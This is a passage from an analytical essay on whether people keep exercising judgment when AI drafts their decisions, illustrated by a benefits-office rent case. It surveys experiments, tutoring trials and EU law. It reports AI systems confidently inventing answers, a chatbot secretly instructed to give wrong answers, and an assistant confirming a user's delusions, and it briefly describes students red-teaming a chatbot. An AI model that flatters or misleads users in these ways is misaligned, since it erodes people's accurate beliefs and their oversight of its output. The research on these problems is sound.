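Trattner's proposed measure comes closer to testing judgment. Months after practising, people would assess claims on new topics without being told which rule to apply. They could accept a claim, reject it or say that the evidence was insufficient. A caseworker who checks where the brother lives because a form reminds her to can apply a rule, but without the reminder she may not notice that residence matters. Noticing this is much of what the trainee contributed, and it is probably among the first abilities people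 lose when they receive drafts in which the question is already settled.

Before an agency can interpret a test taken without the tool, it has to decide which help to remove. A blind caseworker, for example, could keep the software that reads her files aloud and do without the software that drafts decisions. To find out how much unaided skill people need in order to judge well with help, researchers would have to test the same people with and without help, and see whether those who do badly alone also miss the software's mistakes.

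## Do people still judge while assistance is present?

Caseworkers in the benefits office decide nearly every file with the software running, so anyone who wants to know whether they still judge has to watch them use it. An observer can learn more from whether a caseworker notices a wrong draft, and whether she can leave a question open when the evidence doesn't settle it, than from her correction rate, which is a poor guide.

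### How people come to judge less

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. In experiments with a simulated flight task, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people with an automated aid made two kinds of error. They missed events that the aid failed to report (errors of omission) and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). The caseworker who approves the refusal makes an error of omission, since nothing on her screen contradicts the draft or prompts her to ask for the lease. If the lease were in the file and she still approved the refusal, she would be making an error of commission.

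People can make such errors without being lazy. One cause is anchoring, in which an estimate stays too close to the first figure a person saw. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Unlike the wheel's number, a draft letter is about the case being judged, so a caseworker who reads it before the records has more reason to stay close to it.

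People may also mistake an explanation that is easy to read for one they have understood. In *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people without legal training read court judgments, sometimes as an ordinary PDF and sometimes with an AI system that organised and explained the case. With the system they finished faster and felt they understood the decision better, but their comprehension scores did not reliably differ. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest improvement. Still, readers stop when they feel they have understood, so those who overestimate their understanding will stop too early. Chen and colleagues linked each explanation to passages in the judgment because fluent explanations can be hard to verify.

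Checking a draft also takes much longer than accepting it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of drafts are wrong, and that a proper check takes 20 minutes and finds 60% of the errors. A caseworker who checked every file would find one error for about every 18.5 hours of checking. If the supplier reduced the error rate to 1%, she would need more than 55 hours to find one. As the drafts improve, she sees fewer results from checking. The checks also take up her time but benefit the applicant.

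Finally, the screen gives her two buttons, to approve or reject a letter, and both are meant for a file that is ready for a decision. Neither lets her write to the applicant to ask where her brother lives, so she has to think of that herself.

### Saying "I don't know"

In the rent case, the right response to the bank records was to say that they didn't show where the brother lived. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still give that kind of response when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

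The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained on online text tends to invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, participants with AI could ask the live model each question. In the second, those who asked for advice saw one of three wrong answers the model had given earlier, which ruled out technical failures as an explanation. The last three experiments also used prerecorded answers. In each, half the participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and received nothing for declining.

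| Experiment | People | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, prerecorded answers | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, with confidence ratings | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, reminder at each question | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
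| | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The largest drop, from 44% to 3%, comes from experiment 1b alone, but in every experiment people with AI almost stopped declining to answer. They also gave fewer correct answers. In the groups with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. Only experiment 2 asked participants to rate their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. With AI, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake.

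In experiment 2, with no money at stake, people without AI declined 17% of the questions, got 28% right and got the other 55% wrong. People with AI got 89% wrong. That 34-point increase is larger than the 17% of questions declined without AI, so it can't be explained only by people answering questions they would have left blank. Some must also have given up correct answers that they knew or could have worked out.

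Payments made people somewhat more careful. In experiment 2, people with AI asked for advice on an average of 4.93 questions when there were payments and 5.44 when there were none, and they got more questions right with payments. They declined no more often, but in experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payments, they declined 8% of the time, compared with 2% without payments. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no sign that it did.

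People still declined to answer far less often than they should have. With money at stake in experiment 2, participants with AI got 17% of questions right and 81% wrong, an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions. The average loss without AI was about 8 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Experiment 4 most resembles the benefits office because the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it. Declining fell by about as much as in experiment 3, where people had to ask for advice, and accuracy fell slightly more.

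Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to judge, but not their capacity, since participants judged better when they had a reason to. In Sen's terms, they kept the capability but stopped exercising it. That fits the modest improvement with financial incentives, but the confidence ratings suggest that some people may not recognize when they need to judge. Someone who is 73.5% sure of an invented answer may see no reason to leave the question open. She can still say "I don't know", but only if something makes her doubt the answer.

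### What planted errors can show

Following the advice could have been sensible delegation even though the advice was nearly always wrong, because the participants had no way of knowing that it was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the errors rule this out, but whether it is sensible to trust a source depends on what a person knows about it beforehand. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered these film questions correctly. All the models tested failed on the hardest question, about a vehicle in an Italian comedy, but someone who regularly used one of them had some reason to expect a right answer. By Hardwig's standard, she might even have been rational to believe the answer it gave.

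The experiments show that people could not reliably notice when the advice was wrong, even when some of them could have answered correctly alone. They don't show how often ordinary users are misled, which depends on how often the advice they get is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when AI is usually right. They also did not record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere.

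*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people worked through an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions that made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

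People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they scored 25 percentage points higher than people without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had made errors. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny and treating its judgment as one's own. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, for example by using a calculator.

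The 15-point fall when the chatbot was wrong is better evidence of surrender than the 25-point rise when it was right, because someone who checked every answer would also show a rise but not a fall.

The two figures also give a defender of reliance something to work with. If they held however reliable the chatbot was, then one that was right a share *q* of the time would change people's accuracy by

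25*q* − 15(1 − *q*)

percentage points. That is positive whenever *q* is above 37.5%, so even a chatbot that was right only half the time would raise scores by five points. A school that cared only about the average score could reasonably accept this. But the person who gets a wrong answer may not care that the average has risen, especially if the answer is a refusal of her rent.

The pattern persisted under time pressure in the second experiment. In the third, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right, which reduced the surrender but did not eliminate it. People surrendered more often if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on a test of reasoning ability. Because of these differences, the average is a poor guide to what any one caseworker will do.

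### Help with looking and help with concluding

Help may affect judgment differently depending on which stage of the work it supports. The best-known evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments on automation. It classified them using the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, which run from acquiring information to carrying out a decision. As automation took over more of the work, people did better while it worked but worse when it failed, and they were less aware of what was going on. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do.

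Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) disputed how far this extends beyond the laboratory. They studied professional operators in simulated nuclear control rooms and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested their prediction. Professional crews who share a control room may cope better than volunteers doing an unfamiliar task. If so, the harm would depend on training and teamwork as well as on the stage at which the automation takes over.

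Neither side studied AI that writes out its reasons. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the benefits office. They asked 71 university students to audit a shopping chatbot by sending it messages that might make it fail, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. One AI agent suggested messages, another flagged possible failures in the conversation with a category and a level of risk, and a third drafted the report. The student made all the final decisions.

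With help, the average share of messages that made the chatbot fail rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and students tried a wider range of strategies. They treated the suggested messages as optional. Twenty-one students used none of them, 33 used only those, and 17 mixed them with their own. Twenty-four said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not have had. Six said the suggestions anchored them, including one who began writing new messages in the same style.

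The students were much less active once an agent offered a conclusion. They chose the same failure category as the agent on 264 of the 275 messages it flagged (96%), and submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. One student felt more connected to the reports she wrote herself, and said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Park and colleagues conclude that help can replace the judgment it is meant to support when it does the reasoning for people instead of giving them material to reason with.

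The unedited reports are better evidence for this conclusion than the 96% is, because students had chosen in advance which kinds of failure to look for, so they and the agent would often have picked the same category independently. Although students nearly always used the agent's category, they did not accept everything it flagged. The agent reported a failure on 275 of 310 messages, but students counted only 51 as successful attacks, so they did not record a success on at least 224 of the flagged messages. Some complained that the agent reported too much.

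The students also judged for themselves whether they had found a failure, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from an agent persuading them that a harmless reply was a failure. Students with agents had all three, so the study can't separate the effects of suggesting, flagging and drafting. With a 12-minute limit and nothing depending on the report, many people would have submitted a passable draft.

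The evidence gives some reason to think that ready-made conclusions reduce involvement more than suggestions do. But in the rent case, analysis and conclusion are hard to separate. Labelling the brother's transfers "shared finances" looks like analysis, but it settles most of the case. If an agency stopped its software from recommending a decision but left that label in the summary, it would remove the less important part of the help. Errors at the earliest stage, such as the missing lease, may be even harder to notice.

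### Conversations outside the laboratory

Experiments with planted errors can't measure how often people hand over their judgment in everyday life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team used AI models to classify the conversations so that researchers did not have to read people's private messages.

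The study defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A single conversation rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for each of these:

- *reality distortion*, as when the assistant confirms that a user's relatives are conspiring against her;
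- *value judgment distortion*, as when a user relies on it to tell her who is right in a quarrel;
- *action distortion*, as when it writes a break-up message for her and she says she will send it.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development. Software accounted for around 40% of all use, which helps keep the overall rate low.

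Users usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves. They rarely objected to moral judgments, but objected somewhat more often to advice about what to do. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share fell below average when users had visibly acted on the advice and regretted it. Some who had sent messages written by the assistant later said "it wasn't me". A company that trains its assistant on immediate approval might therefore reward replies that users later regret following.

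Clear signs that beliefs had actually been distorted were rarer still, appearing in 0.048% of conversations, and clear signs of distorted actions appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret a decision may never return to say so. The classifications were also approximate. The main classifier came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and labeling a moderate case mild would count as within one level. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

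These rates don't measure the loss of participatory capacity. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes, and say that someone can be disempowered in one situation while keeping all her abilities. Conversely, a caseworker who approves correct drafts all year has accurate beliefs about every file, so she might never appear in such a study, even if she could no longer question any of the drafts.

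### People who take the judgment back

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 students through a semester-long software project at the University of Victoria in Canada. Teams of four or five designed and built a web application, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. The researchers surveyed the students three times and held four focus groups with eight of the 16 teams.

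Some students described gradually giving up control to AI. They first let it make design decisions, then accepted code they couldn't evaluate. Eventually they didn't understand their own programs and could change them only by asking AI again. They felt ashamed and frustrated, and some stopped caring about the work. One called the AI an "intelligent gaslighter". Their accounts suggest that unfamiliar technology, deadlines they couldn't control and the expectation that they would use AI contributed to this. The four-minute caseworker faces at least two of these conditions.

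Other students kept their judgment or recovered it during the project. They had AI work in small steps that they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code, asked it to explain its code, and started a new conversation when it went off track. These students relied on their knowledge of software. Some arrived with that knowledge, while others realised they lacked it and began to learn. The students said that having longer to build the second version helped, as did a lecture and a lab on working with AI.

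The study can't show which of these changes made the difference, since the whole class received them. It also relied on what students remembered and were willing to say in front of teammates, and the researchers avoided teams with serious conflicts. But it does show that surrender need not be permanent, which a six-question experiment could not. Cassee and colleagues add that their multiple-choice survey questions missed the surrender, which became apparent only when students described it in their own words. A benefits agency that asked staff to rate their confidence from one to five might miss it too.

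Knowledge also helps professionals resist bad suggestions, but even experts often fail to. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%, though some of their errors may not have come from following the suggestion.

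The film questions suggest one reason why knowledge isn't always enough. A person may half remember the right colour but have nothing to check the memory against, while the AI's answer sounds certain. The software students could run the code to see whether it worked. A caseworker can't test a household that way, but she can ask the applicant for her brother's lease. This check works only if she knows that a lease would matter and the file stays open long enough for the applicant to send it.

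## Can involvement be protected, and at what cost?

An agency can decide how long a file stays open and what a caseworker sees when she opens it. Researchers have tested several ways of arranging assisted work so that people keep using their own judgment. Most of these tests were short experiments with volunteers. Some of the arrangements help, but all of them require someone's time or effort.

### Judging before seeing the advice

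The agency could have the caseworker record her own view of the household before the draft appears. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think at the moment of decision. Doctors use them too, for instance when they have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but some suggestions were wrong. One group chose first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. Another group saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it.

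Taken together, these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, but they still followed some when they would have done better without AI. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited more than those who don't. An agency that added such a step might therefore annoy its staff and mostly help the caseworkers who already tend to check.

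Later results are mixed. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people in Spain judged the guilt of fictional defendants with help from a system that gave wrong assessments. These misled participants more when they saw them before judging for themselves. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *Who Does What?* mentions findings that forcing can even increase automation bias, and links it to "alert fatigue", in which doctors stop paying attention to frequent interruptions.

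Judging first may also protect a decision without teaching the person anything. Trattner describes three experiments by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) on judging the nutrients in meals. People who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. People did learn when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation.

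Protecting involvement takes time, and how much depends on what the caseworker has to do. In an office with 10,000 cases a year, a 20-minute assessment before every draft would take about 3,330 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Writing one sentence about where the brother lives might take two minutes per case, or about 330 hours a year, though that would still use half the time of a caseworker who has four minutes per file. It might also be more useful than the longer assessment, because she would discover that she couldn't complete the sentence.

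### Evidence for and against

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that cognitive forcing still centers on the machine's recommendation. The explanation covers only the option the system chose, so it doesn't help someone who is considering a different one. Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which presents the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one.

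In the rent case, the screen might list the monthly transfers as evidence that the brother belongs to the household, and the possibility that they are loan repayments as a reason to doubt it. Neither list would include his lease, because nobody had collected it, so the two lists could make the file look complete. A third list, of documents that would settle the question, would probably help the caseworker more than the other two.

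Miller bases the proposal on research into how people make decisions and doesn't report a trial of it. There is some evidence on simpler ways to show people the grounds for an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources, even though it did not say how they supported the answer. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link from the words "shared finances" to the four bank transfers behind them would meet that condition, but a two-page argument about household membership might not.

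### Hints in place of answers

In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, the AI tutor that gave hints avoided the harm done by the chatbot that gave answers. But a tutor that withholds answers helps only if students talk to it, and Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found in *One Click Away* that most students rarely did.

Their two-year trial took place in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, during daily sessions for students who were behind in mathematics. Researchers randomly assigned some year groups to practise on the Khan Academy website with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions without supplying answers. The others had their usual lessons, which could include practice software without an AI tutor. Assignment to Khanmigo raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The estimated effect for a student who took part for the whole second year was 0.14, compared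 with about 0.3 for an average programme of individual tutoring.

Khan Academy practice without AI appears to produce similar gains, so the tutor may have added little. In the second year, 96% of students sent it at least one message, but the median student used it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial tested the website and tutor together, so it can't rule out that the tutor helped students who used it. The programme costs about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars, so it may still be worth buying.

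In other trials, students got help without having to ask for it. Google's LearnLM Team and the education company Eedi describe one in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). It involved 165 students in five British schools. When a student's answer revealed a misunderstanding, the website opened a chat in which an AI drafted messages and a human tutor checked them. Students who had this help later solved 66.2% of problems on new topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had human tutors alone. The trial was exploratory, and a tutor still had to check every message.

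The tutors approved 76.4% of the AI's drafts with almost no changes. Like a caseworker's correction rate, that figure can't show whether they judged the drafts or simply accepted them.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help in a system that required three correct answers in a row. The requirement alone did not improve scores on a later test. Adding the AI produced only marginally significant gains.

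Withholding answers can also backfire. Richardson and colleagues mention a small study in which people who used a chatbot that answered everything did better on an immediate test than people whose chatbot only asked questions, because most of the second group stopped engaging. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, while others find ways around the restriction.

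### Showing people how they use AI

Maier and colleagues therefore left the answers available and tried to change what people asked for. In their experiment, 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without AI. The assistant explained how to approach each problem and gave the full answer only on request. Between problems, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what this might mean for their learning. Some earned points for each correct answer: 10 if they had used no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

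The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51). For example, if people would otherwise have requested answers to 40% of the problems, the feedback would reduce that to about 24%. If they would otherwise have solved 60% of the test problems, it would raise that to about 69%. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points changed either outcome.

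Feedback of this kind is easy to provide and leaves people free to ask for whatever they want. A caseworker might see that she had approved 48 of her last 50 drafts without opening a record. But people practising fractions know that the purpose is practice, whereas she is trying to clear a queue and may already know how little she checks. If her manager also sees the figure, it becomes another target instead of advice.

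### Explanations that address a likely mistake

An explanation may teach more if it addresses the mistake a person is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters with different goals, abilities and preferences. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without AI, then five more alone.

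The ordinary explanation gave a reason for the AI's choice of exercise. The new kind gave a reason why that exercise was better than the one a layperson would probably choose. The researchers predicted the layperson's choice from earlier participants' answers. If the AI recommended running and most people would have picked pilates, the explanation might be that only running counts as cardio and would help the character lose weight. The table shows scores on the last five questions, adjusted for scores on the first five.

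| Help during practice | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice | 39% |
| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% |
| Comparison with the person's own first answer | 43% |
| Comparison with a predicted mistake | 47% |

People who saw comparisons with a predicted mistake were no less accurate during practice than those who saw ordinary explanations, and did significantly better afterwards. Ordinary explanations were not significantly better than no AI, and comparisons with people's own first answers were not significantly better than ordinary explanations. Comparisons with a predicted mistake had only a marginally significant advantage over comparisons with a random alternative.

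The gap between the first and last rows may be overstated, because the researchers removed people who scored close to chance only from the groups with AI. More inattentive people may have remained in the group without it. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation. Everyone took the final test immediately, so the study can't show whether the benefit lasted.

The method also depends on the system usually being right about both the case and the person. In the rent case, the software makes the mistake itself, so it might tell the caseworker that she probably considers the brother a visitor and then explain persuasively why he belongs to the household. This explanation would remove any doubts she had about the draft.

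### Questions that a verdict cannot answer

Trattner proposes giving people tasks that they can't complete by copying the AI's answer. In one example, someone has to judge whether a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only trial studied trained athletes. The AI correctly answers that the evidence is insufficient. If the task requires only a verdict, the person can copy that answer without reading about the trial.

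In a *flip task*, the person picks which change in how the evidence was obtained would change the right response. The options might be that the trial lasted ten weeks instead of eight, studied younger athletes, used a cycling test instead of a running test, or studied adults who don't exercise regularly. Only the last would change the right response. The person can't tell this from the assistant's verdict, so they have to check whether the people in the trial are the people the claim is about.

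Before approving the refusal, the caseworker might have to choose which of three facts would reverse it: the brother sends money weekly instead of monthly, he stays at weekends, or he rents a room in another town. Even if the software had not collected the lease, she would learn that his residence matters.

Trattner predicts that flip tasks would remove the disadvantage of a very reliable assistant, because they require a check however much people trust the assistant. No experiment has tested this part of the theory either. The prediction also assumes that people do the check themselves, but a hurried caseworker could guess or ask another chatbot.

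Somebody also has to write the questions. If the benefits software generated them, they could cover only facts that its designers had thought to include. If nobody in the office had ever considered leases, the correct answer might not be among the options.

### When extra effort is worth imposing

All these measures add friction, meaning effort that a smoother system would remove. Yao distinguishes two kinds. *Formative friction* gives people practice in judging, for example by asking them to state a goal before a system pursues it, or to respond to a counterargument before submitting a claim. *Exclusionary friction* includes needless paperwork, websites that disabled people can't use, and appeals processes that nobody can follow. It falls most heavily on people with little time, money or power.

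A step can be formative for one person and exclude another. Asking where the brother lives gives the caseworker practice in assessing households. But if she then demands a lease from every relative who ever stays the night, applicants have to find the documents and wait longer for help with rent. Yao would require formative friction to be proportionate to the stakes, accessible to disabled people and those working in a second language, and open to challenge from the people who bear it.

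Those conditions are sensible, but they don't show whether a particular step teaches people anything. A compulsory comment box does so only if people think before they fill it in. If most comments say "agreed", the agency should redesign the step or remove it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that excessive disruption can lower performance and trust, which is a reason to use only a few well-placed steps.

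### Assessing students who use AI

Schools have to decide what a student's work proves when AI could have produced it. Yao describes three models of assessment.

*Product-only assessment* grades the finished essay or program. It suits cases where only the product matters, but a student may pass without being able to explain her work. *Authorship enforcement* checks whether the student produced the work under the permitted conditions. It protects tasks where the goal is unaided memory or fluency, but it encourages surveillance and can cast suspicion on students who use AI for legitimate support, including those with disabilities.

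Yao prefers *post-instrumental assessment*, which tests whether the student can answer for work she did with AI. She might have to defend her choice of sources, explain why she rejected an AI suggestion, or apply her argument to a new case. The teacher first decides which ability the student should demonstrate, then which uses of AI would support that ability and which would replace it. Yao advises against collecting every prompt, because the resulting long record reveals little about judgment and a short oral examination may reveal more.

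Giving 120 students a 15-minute oral examination each takes 30 hours, in addition to the time spent marking essays. Oral examinations also favour confident speakers, so a student who is anxious or still learning the language may need to answer in writing. Schools could question a random sample of students, but most certificates would still be based on the finished work.

### Who becomes more capable

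An arrangement that protects judgment on average may do little for some groups. Yao's *distributional audit* checks who becomes more capable through a system and who only receives its outputs. A lawyer who drafts faster with AI may keep the expertise to notice errors, while her client gets quicker service but understands less about the choices she makes for him. An educational platform might give advantaged students open-ended coaching and move disadvantaged ones through narrow exercises. A count of who has access would not show this difference.

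In the benefits office, auditors could ask policy staff, caseworkers and applicants what they could explain, question or change before the software arrived, and what they can now. Policy staff who set the rules for household membership may have learned a lot about families, while caseworkers see fewer original records. Applicants may get faster decisions but have more trouble finding out why a relative counts as a household member.

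Yao doesn't report the results of such an audit. The comparison with the past could be hard, because people tend to remember themselves as more capable than they were. Buçinca and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they checked whether their forcing measures helped everyone equally. People who don't enjoy mental effort benefited less, which the average result alone would have hidden.

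The audit should lead to changes in how people spend their time. Yao recommends assigning hard cases to newcomers and giving experienced workers time to review borderline ones.

### A proposal for measuring participatory capacity

The benefits office could test participatory capacity directly, with the software running and with any assistive technology that a caseworker normally uses. The four measures proposed below adapt methods from existing studies, but nobody has validated them as a set.

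| Measure | What an assessor does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Adds a few wrong drafts about fictional applicants to the caseworker's normal files | Errors that nobody thought to plant, and rules that are unfair but correctly applied |
| Correct results wrongly overturned | Counts how often she changes drafts that an independent panel considers right | Needless requests for documents, and cases in which the panel is wrong |
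| Reasons given under questioning | Plays the applicant, asks why the brother counts and mentions a neighbour's son who didn't | Sound judgment that she can't easily put into words |
| Handling of a changed case | Produces the lease after she has decided, and sees whether she corrects the household, the income and the reasons | Whether she would have asked for the lease herself |

The first two measures need to be read together, because a caseworker who rejected every draft would catch every error. A simple combined score is the share of errors she catches minus the share of correct drafts she overturns, or *c* − *f* in the earlier notation. It is zero for someone who approves everything, rejects everything or decides at random. A caseworker who catches 60% of errors and overturns 1% of correct drafts scores 59 points. A colleague who catches 90% but overturns 40% scores 50. In 1,000 files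 with ten errors, the colleague would correct nine errors and overturn 396 correct drafts.

Planted errors have to be rare to be realistic. In Dratsch and colleagues' study of radiologists, the supposed AI was right on the first ten mammograms, to establish its credibility, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying figures from that simulation directly to practice. If the office planted one error in every 50 files, a caseworker would have to review 1,000 files to see 20 errors. If she caught 12, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%, so the office should use the results to assess teams, not to rank individuals. Using fictional applicants would ensure that no real person received a deliberately wrong letter.

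Some planted errors should be missing evidence, as in the rent case. Writing to the applicant for more information would then count as catching the error. Richardson and colleagues suggest a similar test, using a problem that seems to have a single answer but lacks the information needed to determine one. They also suggest challenging a person's answer partway through and seeing whether she deals with the objection or just gives in.

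The assessor should question the caseworker while she can still consult the software. If she reads its explanation aloud, the assessor can ask about the neighbour's son, and she then has to compare two cases. She may also give convincing reasons that played no part in her decision. Asking her to note the deciding fact before she approves a draft would make this easier to detect.

The office should test caseworkers on comparable files, some under the normal four-minute limit and others with half an hour and full access to the records. If caseworkers do badly in both conditions, they probably need training. If they do well only with more time, they have the ability but the office doesn't let them use it. In Sen's terms, this second problem lies in their circumstances rather than their characteristics, so the remedy is a smaller caseload.

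Testing also changes how caseworkers behave. If they know about the planted errors, they may check more carefully, which could be a benefit, but they may also learn to recognise fictional applicants. If managers punish staff for missed errors, they will start rejecting anything unusual. None of these tests can show whether applicants can get an explanation, or whether anyone can change the household rule. To find that out, the office would have to follow real objections from the first telephone call to the final decision.

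### What EU law requires

If the office were in the European Union, the AI Act would give it legal duties concerning human involvement. The Act treats software as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

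These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists by purpose, including public benefits, and the later one covers AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

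Article 4 concerns AI literacy and began to apply in February 2025. As first adopted, it required providers and users of AI systems to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. The European Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have replaced this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. Neither version requires employers to check whether a trained caseworker can recognise a wrong draft.

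The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An agency may be tempted to avoid the rule by having someone press a button, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture is not enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The refusal might therefore still fall under Article 22, even though the four-minute caseworker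 approved it.

As written, these rules require more than giving a person the final say. Articles 14 and 26 cover much of what the caseworker needs to question a draft, and "necessary support" could reasonably include time. But Article 26 sets no minimum time per file, and neither article requires anyone to measure how many wrong drafts people catch. An agency could show a regulator its training certificates and its reject button even if its caseworkers approved almost every draft without reading it. The AI Act's oversight rules also concern the use of a system after someone has chosen its purpose, so they do little to help people question the household rule.

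Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That would help the applicant if somebody in the office understands the refusal well enough to explain it. Regulators could tie these duties to the staff's actual ability to judge decisions by asking for results from tests with planted errors and changed cases.

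### Why developers may pull the other way

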